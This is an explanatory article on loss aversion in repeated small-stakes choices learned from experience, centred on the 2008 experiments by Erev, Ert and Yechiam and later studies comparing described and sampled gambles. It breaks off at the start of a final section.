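# Loss aversion in repeated small-stakes choices learned from experience

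## What is loss aversion, and why might learning from experience change it?

Loss aversion is the claim that a loss weighs more in people's choices than a gain of the same size. Someone who refuses a coin toss that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails behaves as the claim predicts, because the gain and the loss are equal in size and equally likely. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the idea into prospect theory, the model of risky choice they published in 1979. Economists have since used it to explain why owners ask more for a possession than buyers will pay, and why investors hold so few shares.

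Much of the evidence on risky choice comes from people who chose after reading a description of a gamble. Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn about risks from experience. In 2008, Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Eldad Yechiam reported in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions* that people who choose repeatedly and learn from small gains and losses do not, on average, weigh losses more than gains. Judging that result requires a definition of loss aversion precise enough to test.

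### Prospect theory's value function

In prospect theory people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now, and not as a level of total wealth. For a change of x dollars the value is:

- v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss

The exponents α and β set diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar has less effect as the amount moves away from zero. With an exponent of 0.88, doubling a gain from $10 to $20 multiplies its value by about 1.84 instead of 2. λ (lambda) multiplies the value of every loss. Gains and losses count equally when λ is 1, and a λ above 1 represents loss aversion.

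Loss aversion (λ) and diminishing sensitivity are easy to confuse, but they affect different choices. When someone chooses between $10 for sure and an even chance of $20 or nothing, diminishing sensitivity makes the sure $10 more attractive (a value of 7.59 against 6.98), and λ has no effect because neither option can lead to a loss. If the amounts are losses instead, diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble more attractive, and λ still doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies the value of both options. λ matters only when a gamble is mixed, meaning that it can end in a gain or a loss.

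The simplest mixed gamble is a symmetric one, say an even chance of winning or losing $10. Ten dollars raised to the power 0.88 is 7.59. With λ = 1 the gamble is worth ½ × 7.59 − ½ × 7.59 = 0, exactly as much as not playing. With λ = 2.25 the loss counts for 17.07, so the gamble is worth ½ × 7.59 − ½ × 17.07 = −4.74, about as bad as losing $2.33 for certain. As long as α and β are equal, the curvature cancels and λ alone settles the choice. (Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. On the 1992 estimates an even chance gets a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, so leaving the weights out changes little here.)

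The figures 0.88 and 2.25 come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which fitted the model separately to each of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. The first is the median exponent, which was the same for gains and losses, and the second is the median λ. In one part of the experiment, the students judged how large a win would make an even chance of a given loss acceptable. The median answers were roughly double the loss: $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

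These two constants rest on narrow evidence. The students read the odds of each gamble, and each received a flat $25 whatever they chose, so they couldn't lose money on any gamble. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by saying that, in their experience, paying people according to their choices had made little difference. They also noted that studies with real incentives had found loss aversion too.

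### Why small stakes are the telling case

A refused gamble does not by itself prove loss aversion. Expected utility theory, the standard model in economics, explains the refusal by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. This explanation is sensible for a bet of half one's savings but not for a bet of $10, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000).

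If someone would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at any level of wealth, and the only reason is that their utility of wealth is curved, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, then the next $11 is worth no more to them than the last $10 they own. Each dollar of that $11 is therefore worth, on average, at most ten elevenths as much as each dollar of the $10. Because they would also refuse the bet if they were richer, each further $11 is worth at most ten elevenths of the $11 before it.

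If the last $11 the person owns has a value of 1, the first $11 they win is worth at most 0.91, the next $11 at most 0.83, and all their winnings together no more than 10, however much they win. Each $11 they lose is worth more than the one before. The first is worth 1, the second at least 1.1, and the third at least 1.21. Losing $88 therefore takes away at least 11.4, which is more than any win can add. So this person must turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars, and nobody behaves that way.

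Assuming that the refusal holds only over some range of wealth does not help much. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 whenever they own less than $300,000 would, at $290,000, also have to refuse an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000.

Loss aversion avoids this problem because it attaches value to the change in wealth rather than to the resulting total. With the 1992 parameters and no decision weights, a person refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, but accepts an even chance of losing $100 once the prize exceeds about $251. The required ratio of gain to loss is the same at every scale.

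Rabin's theorem rules out one explanation of small-stakes caution without establishing another. Rabin cites an example from Hansson (1988) in which no loss is possible. A person with one standard type of utility function is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $21 or nothing. That person must then prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 40% chance of paying, whatever the prize. Loss aversion would not explain the indifference either, unless people count missing the sure $7 as a loss. Still, loss aversion (λ) is the leading explanation for caution about mixed gambles over a few dollars, and the utility of wealth explains almost none of it. Evidence that people treat small gains and small losses alike would be a much bigger problem for loss aversion than for expected utility theory.

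### Three kinds of task

Experiments on risky choice differ in how participants learn the odds. In a decision from description, participants read the outcomes and probabilities and then choose, usually once and without seeing a result. In a decision from experience, they start with no information about either and learn by observing results. Experiments set this up in two main ways.

In a sampling task, participants might see two buttons on a screen. Each press shows one outcome drawn from that option, but none of these draws counts. When participants have seen enough, they make one choice that counts. In repeated choice with feedback, every press wins or loses something, and its result appears before the next press. Some versions also show what the other button would have paid. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, use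 "experience-based" only for sampling and warn against confusing it with choice from feedback, but the term more commonly covers both.

This distinction matters for measuring loss aversion. In repeated choice, people must risk money to learn about a gamble, and a run of bad luck can stop them from learning more. In *Experience-Based Decisions and Brain Activity*, Yechiam and Aharon (2012) consider a choice between an even chance of winning or losing $10 and getting nothing for sure. After ten tries at the gamble, about 38% of people will have lost more often than they won. If they then avoid it, and see results only for what they choose, they get no new results that could correct their impression. Their choices could therefore drift towards safety even if λ is exactly 1. Yechiam and Aharon add that participants offered such symmetric gambles do not drift much in practice, but because such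 drift is possible, a low rate of risky choice after many rounds does not directly measure λ.

### The description–experience gap

The best-known difference between the two ways of learning is that people seem to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them. Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly, with feedback, between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble has the higher average, 3.2, and its rare outcome is zero. People chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same problem to their participants in 1979, only 20% took the gamble.

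That comparison changed two things at once, since the 2003 participants learned from experience and also chose many times. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues separated the two with a sampling task in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They split 100 students at the Technion in Haifa into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the options. The other pressed two buttons to sample outcomes for as long as they liked, then made a single choice for real points, worth 2 cents each. There were six problems, and 25 people in each group faced each one.

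One of the problems offered 3 points for sure or a 10% chance of 32. Of those who read the description, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience reduces the influence of rare events, though in one problem the difference was not statistically significant. The choice rates also closely tracked those from Barron and Erev's repeated task (a correlation of 0.93), so learning from observed outcomes is enough to produce the gap, even without repeated choices.

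Simple arithmetic explains much of this. In the problem just described, the median participant drew seven times from the gamble. A 10% event has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of not appearing in seven draws, so roughly half of the participants who drew seven times would choose without seeing the 32. The actual number who never saw it was higher, 18 of 25. Some people drew fewer than seven times, and chance also matters in a group that small. One of the 19 participants who saw the 32 in fewer than 10% of their draws took the gamble, compared with four of the other six.

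Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% event, 285 will see the event exactly twice, the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. More people see it too rarely than too often because a count cannot fall below zero. Later draws also predicted people's choices better than earlier ones did (75% against 59%), and relying on recent draws further reduces an already small sample.

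These results came from small groups and six problems. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled 80 data sets from sampling tasks, with about 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. The gap persisted but was much smaller, at 9.7 percentage points when they scored choices by the rare event and 13.4 when they scored them by agreement with prospect theory. It was about 20 points in problems with one safe and one risky option, but far smaller when both options were risky, where it nearly disappeared on the rare-event score.

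Wulff and colleagues consider sampling error the main cause of the gap. People never saw one or more of the possible outcomes in 36% of the trials where they decided when to stop sampling. But sampling error cannot explain the whole gap, because it persisted in trials where the frequencies people saw were close to the true probabilities. This was true for five of the six problems with enough data to check.

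It is less clear how much of the gap remains after removing sampling error. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in two reanalyses and three new experiments that the gap reversed once they controlled for biased samples. The mix of choice problems probably explains part of the disagreement, since Glöckner's group contributed many of the choices between two risky options, where Wulff and colleagues also found little gap. In *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) fixed the samples to match the true odds exactly. People who had learned by sampling then estimated chances more accurately as frequencies ("2 out of 10") than as percentages, and Nie's group proposes that the format in which people hold the odds in mind adds to the gap.

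None of this involves λ. The 2004 results show why, once one sets the gain problems beside their mirror images in losses:

| Risky option | Safe option | Took the risk, description | Took the risk, experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +32 | +3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of +4 | +3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of −4 | −3 | 72% | 44% |

Experience made people less willing to gamble when the rare outcome was the better one and more willing when it was the worse one, for both gains and losses. A change in the weight given to losses (λ) could not produce that pattern, because two of the problems contain no losses, and in the other two λ multiplies the value of both options and so doesn't affect which is better.

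The small-sample argument also doesn't apply to a symmetric gamble, which has no rare outcome to miss. In seven draws from an even chance of +10 or −10, wins will outnumber losses half the time, so small samples make people's impressions vary without biasing them toward wins or losses. The description–experience gap is a finding about rare events. Testing whether experience also changes how heavily people weigh losses requires separate evidence from gambles in which people can both win and lose.

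## What did Erev, Ert and Yechiam find in 2008?

Earlier experiments on repeated choice gave conflicting results about whether people who learn from feedback avoid losses. Erev, Ert and Yechiam set out to refine the idea of loss aversion so that it would fit both sets of results.

### The conflicting results

The evidence for loss aversion came from a simplified stock market. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues had people divide 100 tokens between a bond and a stock in each of 200 rounds. The bond never lost money. The stock returned four times as much on average but often lost money. Participants knew nothing about the returns in advance and learned from bar graphs shown after each round. They put about 60% of their tokens in the bond. When the experimenters raised every payoff enough to eliminate losses, people invested more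 in the stock.

Barron and Erev (2003) repeated the comparison with two unmarked buttons. One paid about 25 points on average and never less than zero. The other averaged 100 points with a standard deviation of 354, so it lost points on roughly 39% of presses. Over 200 choices, people pressed the safer button 70% of the time. When the experimenters added 1,200 points to every payoff, that share fell to 49%.

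An older experiment, however, gave evidence against loss aversion. Katz (1964) asked people to guess, 400 times, which of two light bulbs would come on. The bulbs were equally likely to light, but a guess on one won or lost 1, and a guess on the other won or lost 4. If λ is 2.25 and values are otherwise proportional to the payoffs, the small bet is worth −0.63 and the large one −2.5. Loss-averse people should therefore have stuck to the small bet, but participants chose it 49% of the time.

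Diminishing sensitivity can account for both results without any loss aversion. In Barron and Erev's first problem, with λ = 2.25 and no curvature (α = 1), the risky button is worth −21 and the safe one +26, which explains why people avoided the risk. But the safe button is also worth more, 4.9 against 4.4, with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and α = 0.5, so that value grows with the square root of the payoff. A win of 400 then counts only twice as much as a win of 100, so the risky button's big wins lose most of their advantage. Adding 1,200 points moves all the payoffs to a nearly straight part of the curve, and the two buttons become almost equal in value (about 35.7 for the risky one and 35.0 for the safe one). In Katz's problem, the equal gains and losses cancel whatever the exponent, so people should be indifferent.

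Thaler and colleagues also found that investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. They attributed this to myopic loss aversion, the combination of loss aversion with a habit of evaluating investments often. The square-root curve leads to the same prediction, so the feedback result doesn't separate the two explanations either. Under that curve, someone who sees only the total of ten rounds in Barron and Erev's problem values the risky option at about 24 and the safe one at 16, whereas in a single round the safe option is worth more.

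### Experiment 1a

Testing the competing explanations against each other required problems in which they predict different choices. Erev, Ert and Yechiam gave 45 Technion students four problems in random order, each for 100 trials. In each problem, the students saw two unmarked buttons and were told nothing about the payoffs. After every press, the result appeared on the button and the computer added it to a running total. A thousand points were worth about 2 US cents, and students went home with the equivalent of $6 to $7.

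In all four problems, the gamble gives an even chance of ending up 1,000 points above or below the safe payoff. Only the safe payoff changes between problems. The table lists the problems by that payoff and gives the value of each option under the two explanations.

| Problem | Safe option | Gamble (even chance) | Safe vs gamble, λ = 2.25, α = 1 | Safe vs gamble, λ = 1, α = 0.5 | Chose safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
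| 1 | 0 | +1,000 or −1,000 | 0 vs −625 | 0 vs 0 | 51% |
| 3 | 400 | +1,400 or −600 | 400 vs 25 | 20.0 vs 6.5 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,000 | +2,000 or 0 | 1,000 vs 1,000 | 31.6 vs 22.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 1,400 | +2,400 or +400 | 1,400 vs 1,400 | 37.4 vs 34.5 | 66% |

The safe option was least popular in Problem 1. If loss aversion drove choice, it would have been most popular there, with an advantage of 625, and would have had no advantage in Problems 2 and 4. The square-root curve ranks the four choice rates correctly, giving the safe option advantages of 0, 13.5, 9.2 and 2.9 from the top of the table to the bottom. The two approaches agree only that people should choose the safe option more often in Problem 3 than in Problems 2 and 4, which they did.

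The first explanation still fails with the 1992 estimates, which combine mild curvature with strong loss aversion. These estimates also make the safe option most attractive in Problem 1.

The experiment could have missed slight loss aversion, but not a λ of 2.25. Choice rates in Problem 1 averaged 51% across the 45 students, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 60% for the average. If α is 0.5, a λ of only about 1.2 would give the safe option the same advantage in Problem 1 that it has in Problem 4, where people chose it 66% of the time. So if equal differences in value lead to similar choice rates, the average λ in this group was probably below 1.2.

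The design also made this result less likely. Students saw only what their chosen button paid, so after bad luck they could have started choosing the safer button more often and looked loss averse in Problem 1. Ert and Erev later repeated the experiment, also showing what the other button would have paid, and found the same pattern with smaller differences.

The data go against the idea that students gambled freely because they had already won points in earlier problems, a "house money" effect. The 11 students who started with Problem 1 chose the gamble 66% of the time, compared with 44% for the other 34, who already had winnings. The researchers also checked whether people took risks to win back losses. Seven of the 11 had a negative total at some point and a total of exactly zero at another, and six of those seven gambled more when their total was zero than when it was negative. These groups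 are too small to show much on their own, but neither check suggests that past results masked an aversion to losses.

### Experiment 1b

In Problem 1 the safe button paid nothing, 100 times in a row if someone kept pressing it. Students may have gambled simply because they were bored. Experiment 1b tested this with 30 new students and a safer button that also produced wins and losses:

- In Problem 5, the safer button won or lost 200 points and the riskier one won or lost 1,000. Students chose the safer button 43% of the time.
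- Problem 6 added 1,000 to every payoff, so the safer button paid 1,200 or 800 and the riskier one paid 2,000 or nothing. Students chose the safer button 72% of the time.

If participants had gambled in Problem 1 because zero bored them, they should have chosen the safer button in Problem 5 more often than they had chosen zero. They chose it slightly less often, and the 43% rate was not statistically different from an even split. Problem 5 also resembles Katz's design, and it produced a similar result 44 years later.

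Experiment 1b doesn't rule out the possibility that people avoided the riskier button in Problems 2 and 6 because it paid nothing half the time and they dislike winning nothing. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, raise this possibility about similar choices from description, and found the preference for safe gains particularly strong when the risky option could pay zero. A dislike of winning nothing may have widened the gap between the gain problems and the mixed ones, but it doesn't affect the even split in Problems 1 and 5, which is the more direct evidence against loss aversion.

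### Larger numbers for the same money

Diminishing sensitivity was also hard to reconcile with most earlier studies of choice from experience, which had fitted models in which people prefer the higher average, with no curvature. Those studies mostly paid a few points per choice, while Experiments 1a and 1b paid hundreds or thousands. Erev, Ert and Yechiam therefore suspected that the nominal payoff, the number displayed, affects how people choose even when the money stays the same.

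In Experiment 2 they randomly assigned 100 students to two groups of 50. One group saw low numbers, with each point worth about half a US cent. The other saw the same payoffs multiplied by 100, with each point worth a hundredth as much. Every student faced two mixed problems and two gain problems, made by adding a constant to the mixed problems' payoffs.

In the first mixed problem, the safe button paid between 0 and 1 point, while the risky button gave an even chance of losing up to 1 point or winning 2 to 3 points. The second used Barron and Erev's distributions, at their original size for the high-number group and divided by 100 for the other group.

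| Problem | Chose safe, low numbers | Chose safe, high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First mixed problem | 49% | 57% |
| The same without losses | 55% | 47% |
| Second mixed problem | 49% | 60% |
| The same without losses | 53% | 50% |

When payoffs were expressed in high numbers, people chose the safe option an average of 10 percentage points more often if the gamble could lead to a loss than if it could not. Thaler's group had interpreted this pattern as loss aversion. When payoffs were expressed in low numbers, the difference was 5 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. The high-number and low-number groups differed significantly, although the money at stake was identical.

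(The February 2008 manuscript has slightly different rates in its table of model predictions. For the first mixed problem with high numbers, and its version without losses, that table has 62% and 52%. The difference is still 10 points. For Experiment 1a the discrepancies are no more than 2 points.)

Prospect theory cannot produce this result with any constant α and λ, because multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every value by 100^α, for gains and losses alike, and so leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The researchers concluded that the value function curves more strongly as the displayed numbers grow. They suggested that large numbers are harder to perceive accurately, or that such numbers remind people of decisions about more serious sums.

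Ert and Erev, who found that nominal payoffs matter in one-shot choices too, later proposed another mechanism. Large numbers may lead people to simplify the problem and look only at the chances of winning and losing. That would make the safe button more attractive in both mixed problems of Experiment 2, because it never produces a loss. It would also explain the even split in Problem 1, where choosing zero avoids a loss but gives up the chance of a gain.

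Looking only at the chance of winning doesn't explain the choices in Problem 4. Both buttons there always paid a gain, so someone who did this would have been indifferent, yet people chose the safe button 66% of the time. Diminishing sensitivity explains that preference better, and neither explanation requires losses to count for more than gains.

### The explorative sampler

The researchers then built a model, the explorative sampler, to account for these results together with those of 40 older experimental conditions. It combines diminishing sensitivity with reliance on small samples. A simulated participant makes each choice as follows:

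1. **Explore or use past results.** The first choice is random. On later trials the participant still sometimes chooses at random, but less and less often. With the fitted parameters and 100 trials, the chance of a random choice is about 84% on the second trial, 37% on the tenth and 11% on the last.
2. **Recall a few outcomes.** When not exploring, the participant draws between one and six past results from each button. Every past result is equally likely to come up, and the same one can come up twice.
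3. **Pull each result towards the average.** Each recalled outcome moves 30% of the way towards the average of everything that button has paid so far.
4. **Convert payoffs into subjective values.** The participant raises each adjusted outcome to the power α, with the same curve for gains and losses. The exponent depends on how much payoffs have varied: α = (1 + V)^(−0.15), where V is the average absolute difference between one payoff received and the next.
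5. **Choose and update.** The participant picks the button with the higher average value in the sample, sees the result and adds it to memory.

The fourth step describes how displayed numbers affect choice. For someone who keeps pressing the risky button in the first mixed problem of Experiment 2, payoffs change by about 1.7 points on average from one trial to the next. This makes α about 0.86, which gives a curve close to a straight line. When the numbers are 100 times larger, the average change is 167 points and α falls to about 0.46, which gives a strongly bent curve.

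The model reproduced all three effects of adding a constant to the payoffs. The constant increased safe choices in Problems 1 and 2, reduced them in Problems 3 and 4, and had little effect with the low numbers of Experiment 2. The model's typical error across all 54 conditions was about 7 percentage points. Some errors were larger. For example, it predicted 40% safe choices in a low-number gain problem where people made 55%. The researchers say it also understates how often people repeat their last choice or follow the best recent result.

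When they added λ to the model as a free parameter, the best-fitting value was exactly 1, and the fit did not improve. This is weaker evidence against loss aversion than it seems, because λ can change the model's predictions in only about eight of the 54 conditions. The others involve only gains or only losses, or offer a choice between a bet and its mirror image, where λ doesn't change which option the model ranks higher. Seven of the eight are the mixed problems from the new experiments, so the estimate largely reflects the results of those experiments.

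It also depends on the form of the curve. With a constant α, the best fit was α = 0.7 and λ = 1.3, but the typical error was larger, at about 9 points. The researchers fitted the model to all 54 conditions at once and held none back to test its predictions.

Later work supports the sampling part of the model. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022) found that models in which people randomly sample past experiences predicted both overall choice rates and individual decisions better than models in which people track a weighted average of payoffs.

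### Limits and applications

Erev, Ert and Yechiam limited their conclusion in three ways. It applies to the average participant, and they expected some people to give more weight to losses and others to gains. It applies to small decisions, where the options differ little in average payoff, and they said they could not tell from their data whether people treat large decisions the same way. They also did not dispute loss aversion in one-shot choices between described gambles, the setting for which Kahneman and Tversky had proposed it, though they noted that other recent studies did.

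They nevertheless saw consequences for investing. In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) had used loss aversion to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds without attracting more investors. Diminishing sensitivity is another possible explanation, since people who barely distinguish a large gain from a moderate one have little reason to accept the risk of shares.

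The two explanations lead to different predictions about the choice between a single company's shares and an index fund with the same expected return and less risk. Loss-averse investors should prefer the fund, while diminishing sensitivity implies indifference, as in Katz's experiment. Real investors hold more individual shares than textbook advice recommends. This counts against loss aversion, though they may do so because they trust their own judgement.

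Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle*, tested for myopic loss aversion in a field experiment with professional traders. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a summary of such an experiment, reports that professional traders show this behaviour. But if the evidence is that people take less risk when they check results more often, it is also compatible with diminishing sensitivity, as the ten-round calculation above shows.

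The researchers also applied their work to safety rules. A pedestrian at a red light can save a few seconds by crossing, at a small risk of a terrible accident. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, they should be too careful, and enforcing the rules should add little.

Suppose crossing saves time worth 1 unit but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000. Crossing loses about 1 unit on average, so the pedestrian should wait. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, crossing looks even worse, at about −3.5. With the square-root curve and λ = 1, the large loss shrinks so much that crossing is valued at about +0.95, so the pedestrian crosses.

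Relying on small samples has the same effect. Someone who recalls six earlier crossings, each with that risk, has a 99.4% chance of recalling no accident. In other situations, diminishing sensitivity and small samples can have opposite effects, and then no simple advice follows from the model. In this case both make people take too many risks, and Erev, Ert and Yechiam concluded that enforcing safety rules is worth more than one would estimate by assuming that people are loss averse, or even that they are rational.

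## Is it experience that removes loss aversion?

In 2008 Erev, Ert and Yechiam had students learn about gambles from feedback, but they did not describe the same gambles to anyone, so they could not tell why the students treated gains and losses alike. It could have been because the students learned from experience, because the sums were tiny, or because they saw two options side by side on every trial.

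Descriptions often fail to produce loss aversion, so experience may not be what removes it. Yechiam and Hochman (2012), in *Losses as modulators of attention*, name five studies in which people who read about symmetric gambles did not avoid them. Other evidence suggests that experience does matter. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, cite a review of 24 studies of symmetric gambles, of which only four found loss-averse choices, and all four used described gambles.

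### Described gambles without feedback

Ert and Erev gave 150 students 17 described problems and paid each student according to one randomly drawn choice. Half the students read the payoffs in sheqels, and the other half read the same payoffs in agorot (100 agorot make a sheqel, which was worth about 27 US cents).

When students in the agorot group read about an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agorot and were asked whether they wanted to play, 32% accepted. When the same students chose between that gamble and "0 with certainty", 49% chose the gamble. When the amounts were given as 10 sheqels, the wording of the choice made almost no difference (53% and 52%).

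The 49% matches the rate at which the 2008 students took their gamble of ±1,000 points. In their button task, too, zero was an option to select rather than a refusal to play. The exact match is partly luck, since the described gamble was worth more than 100 times as much money. Still, people can be neutral about small losses without any feedback. When people are asked whether they want to play, refusing leaves things as they are, so a refusal may reflect a preference for doing nothing, as David Gal has argued, as well as the weight of the loss.

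Students might also have gambled freely because a show-up fee covered their losses. Ert and Erev therefore recruited 72 others who earned 20 to 32 sheqels in a separate experiment and could lose up to 20 in this one. Of these, 58% preferred an even chance of winning or losing 20 sheqels to an even chance of winning or losing 10.

Across their experiments, Ert and Erev identified six conditions that make people more likely to choose as loss aversion predicts:

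1. The safe option is to leave things as they are.
2. The safe option also gives the best chance of ending with a gain. A sure 500 agorot does so against an even chance of +1,500 or −500, and only 38% took that gamble.
3. The payoffs are large numbers, even if the money is the same. With the amounts in sheqels (5 for sure, or +15 or −5), 51% gambled.
4. The stakes are high.
5. Much more attractive gambles appear in the same list. When ±10 was the worst of seven gambles, 34% preferred it to ±2. When it was in the middle of the list, 62% did.
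6. The experiment is long, gives no feedback and makes average payoffs hard to work out. Over 90 problems with unequal odds and nearly equal averages, people chose the riskier option 41% of the time.

The last of these leaves a possible role for feedback. In the 90-problem experiment, people did not avoid losses in the early trials but began to as they made more choices. Ert and Erev suggest that people drift towards simple rules, such as picking the option with the better worst outcome, when the rule costs them little. Feedback might prevent that drift, though this is speculation.

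### Higher stakes

To test the effect of stakes, Ert and Erev had 46 students choose between zero and an even chance of winning or losing 10 sheqels, and between zero and the same gamble for 100 sheqels (about $27). They again paid out one choice at random. Of the students, 48% chose the small gamble and 22% chose the large one.

The students also faced versions of the choice without losses. When they could take 10 sheqels for sure or an even chance of 20 or nothing, 43% gambled. When the amounts were ten times larger, 26% did. Higher stakes made the students more cautious whether or not they could lose, so ordinary risk aversion explains the change at least as well as loss aversion does.

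The 48% may also reflect a weak aversion to losses. In most models of noisy choice, people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With an exponent of 0.88, multiplying the payoffs by ten makes that difference 7.6 times larger. A preference that leads 78% of people to refuse ±100 would then lead about 54% to refuse ±10, close to the 52% who did.

This can't be the whole explanation, because small sums did affect other choices. When the students chose between ±2 sheqels and an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize, raising the prize from 8 to 12 sheqels increased the share who took the riskier gamble from 36% to 79%. If λ were near 2, people that sensitive to a few sheqels should have clearly avoided the ±10 gamble.

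### Description compared with sampling

None of this measures what experience adds, because that requires people to face the same mixed gambles in both modes. Busch and Pachur report the largest such comparison in *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?*, a 2026 conference talk. They used prospect theory to re-analyse every data set they could find with mixed gambles in both modes, covering more than 430 people per mode. Loss aversion was stronger in decisions from experience. A large new study, with more mixed gambles than most of the older studies, gave the same result.

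The re-analysis alone is less decisive than it sounds. An earlier version, *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?* (Busch and Pachur, 2024), covers six data sets, with 485 people choosing from experience and 439 from description. Busch and Pachur found a small difference in λ (an effect size of 0.14), which they judged not credible on those data. The 2026 totals fit the same six data sets, so the firmer conclusion probably comes from a changed analysis, and the new study matters more than the re-analysis. The 2026 abstract gives no values of λ, so the size of the difference is unknown.

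One of the six data sets has published estimates, in *How (in)variant are subjective representations of described and experienced risk and rewards?* (Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig, 2016). In that study, 104 people faced the same 114 problems twice, at least a week apart, once from description and once after drawing as many samples as they liked. The researchers fitted the model to the frequencies each person had seen, so unlucky samples could not be mistaken for a change in preference. The estimated λ was 1.05 for described gambles and 1.15 for experienced ones, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to 0.22, which includes zero. When the researchers simulated people whose λ was identical in both modes, they estimated it at 1.06 and 1.09.

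λ understates how much losses counted in these choices. The model's decision weights also differed between gains and losses. At an even chance the weight is δ/(1 + δ), where δ sets the height of the weighting curve. For described gambles, δ was 0.81 for gains and 1.53 for losses, which makes the weights 0.45 and 0.60. Multiplying the loss weight by λ and dividing by the gain weight gives the total pull of a loss relative to an equal gain:

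| | λ | Weight of an even chance to win | Weight of an even chance to lose | Total weight of loss relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Experience | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.7 |

Someone with these average parameters would turn down a symmetric gamble in both modes. The increase from 1.4 to 1.7 is no more certain than the increase in λ, because the estimates of δ also overlap between the modes. But the table makes the 2026 finding less surprising. The model Busch and Pachur described in 2024 has a weighting curve with no adjustable height, so any extra weight on losses would have to appear in λ.

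Kellen and colleagues suggest regret as a reason for the difference. When people judge the odds from a sample, they can blame a loss on their own judgement, whereas with stated odds they can blame chance. Expecting to blame themselves may make the loss seem worse.

### Prices and choices

Whether people avoid losses after sampling also depends on whether they are valuing gambles or choosing between them. Seidler's 2026 poster, *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience*, reports an experiment on each task. When people sampled single gambles and put a value on them, they gave losses no extra weight. When they sampled two gambles with the same average and chose one, they preferred gambles with only positive outcomes to those that could lose.

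Seidler (2025), in *The Impact of Numerical Cognition on Economic Judgments*, reports three experiments in which people priced gambles. In the largest, 276 people watched ten numbers drawn from each gamble, then picked the point in a list at which they would rather have a sure amount than the gamble. For gambles with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 40 points, a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 with a linear value function implies a price of about −9. The average price was +2.6, and in the other two experiments it was +1.4 and +1.0.

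Much of the overpricing looks like an error in averaging positive and negative numbers, so it does not necessarily mean that people liked the gambles. A separate group of 254 people, who only estimated the average of the same kind of sequence, overestimated it by 1.8 points. For sequences averaging zero, their estimates did not differ reliably from the prices. Even after subtracting the averaging error, the prices show no aversion to losses.

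The choice experiment is harder to interpret because the abstract gives no choice rates. The gambles in each pair also had different ranges, so some people may have avoided the wider spread rather than the losses. A gamble with no possible loss also gives the best chance of ending with a gain. This is the second condition on Ert and Erev's list, and it does not require a λ above 1.

### Could the type of experience explain the conflict?

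All six data sets in the re-analysis come from sampling tasks, as do Seidler's experiments, whereas Erev, Ert and Yechiam used repeated choice with feedback. This suggests, but does not show, that sampling preserves or strengthens loss aversion while feedback removes it. The Technion Prediction Tournament, a competition to predict people's choices, collected data on mixed gambles with both tasks, so a direct comparison of λ should be possible.

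Repeated choices might be expected to differ from a single choice made after free sampling. Lejarraga and Hertwig explain in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (2016) that people making repeated choices must balance earning money against gathering information. Someone may press the risky button partly to gather information, which would raise the rate of risky choice and hide a mild aversion to losses. A single choice after free sampling provides no information for later choices. A loss in that choice is also final, while a player with 60 rounds left can hope to win it back.

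Other differences between the experiments could matter as much. The 2008 mixed gambles on which choices split evenly had 50-50 odds, while the later data sets cover many probabilities, and Ert and Erev found more caution with unequal odds. Kellen and colleagues had people make 114 choices per session and played out only one of them, which resembles the long experiments without feedback in which people come to avoid losses. This design would affect choices from both description and sampling, but the effect could be stronger after sampling because averages are harder to work out from a stream of samples than from a description.

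### The chance of losing

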